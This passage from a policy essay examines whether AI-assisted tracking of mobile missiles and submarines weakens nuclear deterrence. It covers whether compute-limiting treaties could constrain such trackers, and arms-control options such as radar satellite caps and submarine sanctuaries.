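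The kinds of weapons China is building also don't clearly show whether it fears being tracked. Silos are a strange choice if its main fear is being found, since commercial satellites have already located them. They make more sense if China wants an attacker to use up warheads, including on silos that may be empty, or if it plans to launch on warning, though CSIS counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit. China is also expanding its mobile force, which suggests it doesn't expect the United States to track most of the launchers. Quieter submarines would be harder to detect with passive sonar whether or not the hunter used AI.

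Bracken makes the most direct link between China's nuclear buildup and AI. In 2019, the US Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China would double its nuclear forces within a decade, and Bracken wrote that this "may reflect" Chinese awareness of how well AI could search for missiles. China's stockpile has since more than doubled, but that does not show he was right about the cause, since every other explanation also predicts growth.

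### The attacker's doubts

The main reason for calm is that the attacker is uncertain too. Wu writes in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China has long relied on "first strike uncertainty", keeping an opponent from being confident that a disarming strike would completely succeed. China doesn't have to know that its missiles would survive, as long as the attacker can't rule out that some would.

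Better tracking doesn't easily remove this doubt, because the attacker can't test its system in advance against crews hiding in a real war.

Wu's results give this argument some historical support. From 1984 to 2010, China's ability to retaliate was far from certain, but neither superpower attacked. This is weak evidence that uncertainty deterred them, because they may never have had a strong reason to attack. A war over Taiwan could give the United States a stronger reason, especially if it thought China was about to use nuclear weapons first.

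The same uncertainty affects the two sides differently. Suppose both think there is a 20 percent chance that tracking works well enough for a disarming strike. The attacker doesn't attack because it sees an 80 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, while the defender wants more missiles because it sees a 20 percent chance that its deterrent would fail. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister quoted by Geist and Lohn, similarly said of NATO that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took a 95 percent chance to reassure the Europeans.

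Uncertainty is therefore much better at preventing a planned attack than at preventing an arms race or a mistaken launch. A state that doubts its opponent's caution may not wait to find out whether a warning is false, even if the opponent never intended to strike.

### Are secret trackers more dangerous than known ones?

A tracker that nobody suspects causes no arms race and no hasty launch. But it leaves the other side's weapons exposed, because a state has no reason to change its routes or buy decoys against a threat it doesn't know about. If the state discovered the tracker during a crisis, through a spy or the sudden loss of several launchers, it would have hours to respond, whereas the Soviet navy had years to respond to American tracking.

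A tracker that the other side suspects but can't confirm is probably worse than a well-kept secret or a known capability, because the other side fears it without knowing which countermeasures would work. Bracken notes that Cold War satellites could count missiles, with difficulty, while a picture of a data center shows nothing about the software inside. A state without a working tracker can't easily prove that it has none, and it may not want to, because, as Geist and Lohn point out, an opponent's fear is useful in a crisis.

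Other parts of a tracking system are easier to see. Geist and Lohn estimate that covering one moving launcher takes five 100-kiloton warheads or three 475-kiloton warheads if the missiles fly for ten minutes. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same. An attacker who wanted to save warheads would have to move weapons close to the launchers, where the other side could see them. Seeing them would give the other side some warning, but it could also convince a frightened government that it had to fire first.

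Satellites can prevent escalation by easing fears of an impending attack, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. But Igor Morić, a Princeton researcher, cautions in the article that too much transparency can be dangerous. For example, up-to-the-minute knowledge of where China's launchers are could undermine its ability to retaliate and make nuclear war more likely.

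### How to recognize a reaction to AI

The timing so far suggests that AI was not the original cause of China's fear of being tracked. *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) reported growing pressure in China's military for a higher state of alert. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) said that American capabilities might push China to expand its forces or adopt launch on warning. Both were published before the Pentagon's best-known AI projects began, though AI could have strengthened the fear since then.

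Documents showing that planners chose a weapon or changed a patrol because of machine learning would be better evidence than statements that AI threatens deterrence, because governments can use such statements to justify weapons they already wanted.

The strongest evidence that armies are responding to AI in particular would be countermeasures that make sense mainly against algorithms. An army might, for example, paint launchers with patterns designed to confuse a neural network, or stage misleading peacetime exercises to spoil its training data. More missiles, deeper tunnels and quieter submarines are weaker evidence, because they would also help against an attacker without AI. Outsiders might never learn of countermeasures aimed at AI, because revealing them would help an opponent train a better network.

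Pakistan and North Korea could be a clearer test than China. Both rely on mobile missiles, and Bracken wrote in 2020 that they had been slow to recognize the threat from better tracking. If either changed how it moved its launchers soon after a rival demonstrated an AI tracker, and no new satellites or missile defenses could explain the change, AI would be the most likely cause.

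## Could a treaty that limits computing constrain tracking?

A treaty that limits AI computing would probably not stop a nuclear state from building a tracker. One of the strictest drafts bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 400,000 times the computing needed to train the basic image network in the earlier estimates. Such a treaty could still help by slowing the development of general AI systems that might design cheaper sensors. To restrict tracking itself, states would have to limit satellites, underwater sensors and drones, or agree on what their navies may do at sea.

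### Three ways to limit computing

Most proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a law or treaty applies. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, but its developer can estimate the training compute in advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, therefore describes thresholds as a first filter for models that may pose a high risk.

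Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless its developer can show otherwise (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The developer of such a model has extra duties, but the law does not ban the model. The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, uses the same threshold.

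Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI much smarter than humans to threaten humanity's survival. Their draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers may also use up to 10²³ FLOP to continue training a model that existed before the agreement.

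A second design is to register and monitor large groups of chips. Under the draft, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators must be in a facility that its government has declared. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments have 120 days to find and consolidate such clusters, and must then update a register of them every 90 days. Biden's order also required owners to report clusters, but only those capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s.

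The third design limits the total number of chips. The draft lets a council, initially just the United States and China, cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related "Compute Pause Button". Governments would control access to chips through licenses and export rules, or require hardware that lets very large clusters run only with authorization.

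### How far trackers fall below the thresholds

The table compares the estimated training compute of several models with these thresholds. Gaps are in orders of magnitude, so a gap of 2 means a factor of 100.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Draft's approval level, 10²² | Draft's ban, 10²⁴ | EU, 10²⁵ | United States, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic image network | 2.4×10¹⁸ | 3.6 below | 5.6 below | 6.6 below | 7.6 below |
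| Image network 100 times larger | 2.4×10²⁰ | 1.6 below | 3.6 below | 4.6 below | 5.6 below |
| Largest TESSERA v2 model (civilian) | about 5×10²¹ to 6×10²¹ | 0.3 below | 2.3 below | 3.3 below | 4.3 below |
| Image network 100 times larger, with 100 times as many examples | 2.4×10²² | 0.4 above | 1.6 below | 2.6 below | 3.6 below |
| Basic sonar network, trained on ten years of recordings | 8×10²³ | 1.9 above | 0.1 below | 1.1 below | 2.1 below |
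| Sonar network 100 times larger, same recordings | 8×10²⁵ | 3.9 above | 1.9 above | 0.9 above | 0.1 below |

The draft would ban only the last model, and a navy would have little reason to train it. Even if the estimates were 100 times too low, the first two image networks would still be well below 10²⁴ FLOP.

The European threshold covers only general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a sonar network of any size. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Specialized models are exempt, even above that level.

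The draft's limit on clusters would affect trackers more than its limits on training. Sixteen accelerators could train the basic image network in about six minutes and the larger one in about ten hours, so the cluster limit would not prevent training either one. But running the larger network on a million square kilometers of images every ten minutes takes about 270 accelerators, which the state would have to declare and open to monitoring. Monitoring would not stop the search, because the draft allows declared facilities to keep running existing models.

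A cap on total chips would have to be extremely low to constrain tracking. The 270 accelerators are less than 0.3 percent of those in a data center with 100,000. A nuclear state that had to ration chips would probably supply its armed forces first.

A treaty would cover more trackers if it also counted inference compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree about whether thresholds should include it. To classify a year of sound from 1,000 arrays, the basic network would use about 2.5×10²² FLOP and the larger network about 2.5×10²⁴, which is above the draft's ban at 10²⁴. But a general model with 100 billion parameters would also reach 10²⁴ FLOP after producing about five trillion tokens, so the rule would cover popular chatbots too.

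Better algorithms could widen the gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If trackers improved at the same rate, the gap would grow about tenfold every two years unless the treaty lowered its thresholds. The draft addresses this by restricting research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, but it allows and even encourages research on specific applications.

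### What a lower threshold would also cover

A treaty's threshold would have to be as low as about 10¹⁸ FLOP to cover the basic image network. The chip in a 2023 iPhone, running at a third of its maximum speed, could do that much computation in a few days. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

A threshold that low would apply to much ordinary research. A hospital that trained the same network on a million X-ray images, with 100 passes through them, would use the same amount of computing as an army training it on satellite images. The largest TESSERA model, which can map crops and land use, took about 2,000 times as much. Weather models can be larger still, and the European guidelines list weather forecasting among the specialized uses that remain exempt above 10²³ FLOP.

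A moderately low threshold could even restrict the wrong models. At 10²¹ FLOP, it would cover TESSERA but not the basic launcher detector or a detector 100 times larger. Training compute, though a rough guide to how capable a general model is, indicates very little about what a specialized model is for.

A treaty could set a lower threshold for models trained on satellite images or underwater sound. Biden's order did this for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which developers had to report above 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. But a lower threshold could also affect civilian work, since farmers and foresters use the same images and biologists use hydrophones to study whales. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would also still be about 40,000 times the computing used for the basic image network.

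Scher and colleagues did not write their draft to stop trackers, and a clearer version might not cover them. They acknowledge that the draft's definition of AI may be too broad, and suggest refining it to leave out obviously safe systems, such as image recognition.

### Could inspectors recognize a launcher detector?

A launcher detector and a crop mapper can have the same design and do the same arithmetic but differ in the labels in their training data. Above 10²² FLOP, the draft gives inspectors supervised access to the training code and data, where they might notice thousands of labeled missile launchers. Below that level, training requires neither approval nor monitoring, and the two smallest image networks in the table are below it.

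The final step in making a detector can take very little computing, because developers often adapt an existing foundation model. Adapting the basic network with 100 passes over 10,000 images would take 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP, or about a minute on one accelerator. The draft's limit for further training is about four million times as high.

Inspectors could instead test a finished network by showing it pictures of launchers. A state would have good reason to refuse, because the test would also show which disguises and decoys fool its detector. Even if the network recognized launchers, that would not prove its owner was planning a first strike. The owner might use it to warn of a missile launch, find conventional missiles in a regional war, or count launchers under an arms-control treaty.

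Finding the computers would be difficult too. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They think intelligence agencies can probably find those with about 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The larger image network would need 270 accelerators, and the basic one would need three. A treaty on general AI would be much easier to verify than one on trackers, because inspectors would be looking for much larger data centers.

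### How such a treaty could still help

The best reason to expect a compute treaty to protect nuclear forces is that it could slow general AI. In Pimpale's scenario, the danger comes from AI that does most of the engineering for new satellites, drones and interceptors, and the draft treaty would severely restrict that kind of AI. It would ban training runs above a limit that is less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok-3. Even DeepSeek-V3, a much smaller model, used three times that limit. Scher and colleagues themselves list AI capabilities that undermine deterrence and encourage first strikes among the dangers that a halt could reduce.

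The scenario also depends on one state getting far ahead of the other. If the United States and China had to stop at the same threshold, and each had inspectors in the other's data centers, neither could easily gain a large lead. The draft would restrict research on faster AI chips too. Any delay would give the defender more time to buy decoys, install sensors near home and build quieter submarines, although the defender would have to do so without better AI.

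It is less clear whether a treaty would constrain very large simulations. A million full simulations of ocean sound would require about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 16 accelerators about 250 years, so a navy could run them only in a large data center, where inspectors would see the chips. But the draft's threshold applies to training runs, and simulating sound in water does not train a model. A treaty could count simulations that produce training data toward the model's total, but it would then need a rule to separate them from simulations for designing ships or predicting earthquakes.

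How much a treaty could slow general AI depends on which models exist when it takes effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Anyone can download many of these, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments could stop people from using them. The draft would limit further training of these models but would not take them away from anyone.

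Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could already cause catastrophic harm, or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. That would require much more intrusive inspection. A treaty might delay the threat if states signed it before AI could do most engineering work. If they signed it later, each state would keep whatever advantage it already had.

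### Military exemptions

Armed forces are the most likely users of a tracker, and the AI Act does not apply to them. *Article 2*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A civilian system that an army adopts is also exempt, according to the explanatory text on the website of DATUREX, a data-protection company. France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member, could therefore use a sonar model of any size without complying with the Act.

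The exemption's boundaries are unclear. According to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. A model that finds trucks in satellite images could serve police and border guards in peacetime and a missile force in war.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* says one of the EU's reasons for the exemption is that defense policy is subject to public international law. A treaty is international law, so it would not need the same exemption, and the draft by Scher and colleagues has no general one. The draft allows exceptions for particular activities, such as medical technology, but the United States or China could veto any of them. The US Navy would therefore need China's consent to train a sonar network with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

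The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive facilities, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring of their data centers. Resistance would be especially strong at a data center that ran a tracker, since its computers would hold the estimated positions of missiles belonging to the inspectors' own countries. Russia might be the hardest country to satisfy, because it would have no seat on the council at first.

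### Limiting radar satellites

A treaty meant to protect mobile launchers could limit radar satellites directly. According to the curve in the Congressional Budget Office's study, 20 large radar satellites would have a given place in view only about 27 percent of the time. A cap of 20 on each side would leave launcher crews long gaps in which to move, however many chips the attacker had.

Satellites are also easier to count than chips. Other states can track them from the ground with radar and telescopes, and an antenna of 40 square meters is large enough to see. They would find it harder to tell how the owner uses the antenna, because the same radar can switch between detecting parked vehicles and moving ones. A treaty would therefore do better to limit the number of satellites, or their power and antenna area, than to ban moving-target radar.

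Small satellites would make it harder to count satellites under a treaty. A hundred ICEYE satellites can search only about as much ground as one large radar satellite, but they pass over a place far more often. A cap on total antenna area would allow too many of them, and a cap on numbers would count each one the same as a satellite with 100 times its capacity. Many also belong to companies that sell images to several governments, so negotiators would have to decide which country's limit they count toward.

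The usual objection to a broad ban on radar satellites is that they also verify arms control. Scher and colleagues list four treaties that banned interference with "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors: SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and START I. Now that New START has expired, the United States and Russia depend even more on their own satellites to count each other's weapons. A broad ban would make it harder to agree on later limits on missiles.

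The objection is much weaker against a cap. An analyst who wants to count the launchers at a garrison can wait days for a good image, while an attacker tracking launchers in the field needs a new image every few minutes. START I relied on this difference. Each side had to display some of its mobile launchers in the open when the other asked, so that satellites could count them, but the launchers could stay in their shelters the rest of the time.

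It would be harder to persuade armies to give up satellites they want for conventional war. Germany is buying radar images to protect its brigade in Lithuania, and the United States wants satellites to do the work of its retired JSTARS aircraft. Those satellites would help track tanks and ships as well as nuclear launchers. A state would lose all of these uses under a cap of 20, so it would agree only if its opponent's confidence mattered more to it.

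### Seabed arrays, drones and attack submarines

A cap on underwater sensors could make missile submarines less safe, because states also use sensors to protect their own. China uses arrays near Hainan to listen for American attack submarines approaching its bastions, and Atlantic Net should help protect British missile submarines. A treaty would therefore have to restrict where states put their arrays, for example by keeping them out of each other's patrol areas. This would be difficult around Japan, where sensors that protect Japanese waters can also detect Chinese submarines on their way to the Pacific.

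Compliance would also be hard to check, because satellites can photograph a cable-laying ship but not an array on the seabed. Some arrays are also used to verify arms control, including the hydrophones in several oceans that help detect nuclear explosions banned by the 1996 test-ban treaty. An agreement could exempt these arrays by name, as long as their owners shared the recordings.

Baker writes that states could restrict underwater drones by controlling exports of the technology, limiting its legal uses, or agreeing on rules of conduct and on measures to build confidence about vessels with both civilian and military uses. She expects these measures to be inadequate on their own, because parts for aerial drones routinely escape export controls. The United States would also have to protect its own drones while restricting those of its opponents.

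A limit on the number of drones would matter most for the largest networks. Stefanick's relay would need about 100,000 drones if each could signal 10 kilometers, or 1,000 if each could signal 100 kilometers. A limit of a few hundred would rule out both. But drones are small, and navies and companies also use them to find mines, inspect cables and map the seabed, so inspectors would have trouble counting the ones used for tracking.

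Attack submarines are far easier to count, because they are large, few shipyards can build them and satellites can photograph them in port. Regehr (2018), in *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic*, writes that military planners have assumed the United States would need five attack submarines to track one missile submarine. At that rate, the whole American force of about 50 could track ten missile submarines, and a force capped at 30 could track six. But navies also need attack submarines to sink ships, gather intelligence and protect their own fleets, so few countries would accept a cap just to reassure an opponent about the safety of its missile submarines.

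### Sanctuaries for missile submarines

States could agree not to hunt each other's missile submarines, instead of counting hardware. During the Cold War, some arms-control analysts proposed sanctuaries, areas where one side's missile submarines could patrol and the other side's hunters would not go. According to Brooks, an American ambassador who had commanded an attack submarine, advocates of sanctuaries argued that effective submarine hunting would put a state under pressure to use its sea-based missiles before losing them, as happens with vulnerable missiles on land.

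The Soviet analyst Aleksey Arbatov proposed sanctuaries for both superpowers in the 1980s. In a speech in Murmansk in October 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev suggested that the West limit its anti-submarine patrols in Arctic waters, and that experts from the countries concerned settle where the limits would apply. The United States did not agree to the proposal.

American naval officers saw Arbatov's proposal as one-sided. The Naval Submarine League's *Zones of Peace* endorsed an analysis that called it good for the Soviet Union and bad for the United States, and treated it as a threat to freedom of the seas. The complaint had some merit, because Soviet missile submarines needed protection in waters near home, while American ones were already safe in the open ocean. The United States would have given up much more than it gained.

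The US Navy also thought that threatening Soviet missile submarines was useful. According to an account of the debate by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1986), supporters of the strategy hoped it would press Moscow to end a conventional war or deter it from starting one. They also expected the Soviet Union to keep many of its attack submarines at home to guard the missile submarines instead of sending them to sink ships in the Atlantic. A sanctuary would have freed those attack submarines for other work.

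Regehr replies that the United States would gain from a sanctuary too. If Russian missile submarines were safe in the Arctic, they would not need to move into the Atlantic or Pacific, where they would be closer to American cities and could strike them with less warning. Russia would also have less reason to keep its submarines on high alert or plan to fire early. These benefits depend on Russia believing that the United States would keep its promise in a crisis.

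ACDIS's *Partitioning Nuclear Oceans* suggests a more balanced version, in which several nuclear powers would each have a zone for their own missile submarines. Other countries' warships could still enter if they carried no nuclear weapons, but could not trail the submarines there. The waters it considers include the Gulf of Mexico, the South China Sea, seas next to Russia and part of the Bay of Bengal. A zone in the South China Sea would be especially controversial, because several of China's neighbors claim parts of it and might see the zone as support for China's claims.

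### What a sanctuary would change

A sanctuary would be most useful for preventing trails that begin in peacetime. If hunters stayed outside a bastion until the day they broke the agreement, they would have, in Stefanick's example, only a 1 percent chance of finding all five missile submarines in the first 30 days of searching, not counting travel time. But if five hunters had each already followed a submarine from port, they could all attack within hours. Keeping hunters away from the ports and exits would therefore matter more than making the sanctuary very large.

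Violations would be hard to prove. If an attack submarine entered a state's waters, that state would need to show recordings as proof, which would reveal where its sensors were and how well they worked, so it might prefer to say nothing. The other state could also deny responsibility, or claim that its submarine was following an attack submarine rather than a missile submarine.

But a sanctuary might not need much verification if a violation gave so little immediate advantage. A navy could also protect its own sanctuary with sensors, mines and aircraft, as Russia and China already do in their bastions. An agreement would reduce how often foreign submarines encountered those defenses, and so reduce the risk of a collision or an accidental attack.

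Countries could begin with informal promises instead of a formal treaty. In 1991, without a treaty or inspections, the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would withdraw short-range nuclear weapons from their ships and submarines. Regehr wrote in 2018 that neither country's attack submarines had carried them since. Each side could similarly promise not to trail the other's missile submarines, perhaps in one sea or for one year, and watch for signs that the other was keeping its promise.

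China has asked the United States and its allies not to threaten its missile submarines, according to a study that Regehr cites. Some American analysts also favor restraint. Stefanick quotes David Logan, who suggests limiting anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines to reduce the risk of nuclear war, even if this puts the United States at some disadvantage in a conventional war. But a March 2018 US submarine force document described threatening an opponent's strategic forces as a main role of attack submarines.

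Restraint would be hardest to maintain during a war over Taiwan. American submarine crews would want to sink Chinese attack submarines that leave from the same bases and cross the same waters as China's missile submarines, and the crews could not always tell the two apart. The United States could promise to stay out of one part of the South China Sea, but China would then have reason to shelter its attack submarines there too. A promise that applied only in peacetime would avoid this problem and still prevent the trailing that a surprise attack depends on.
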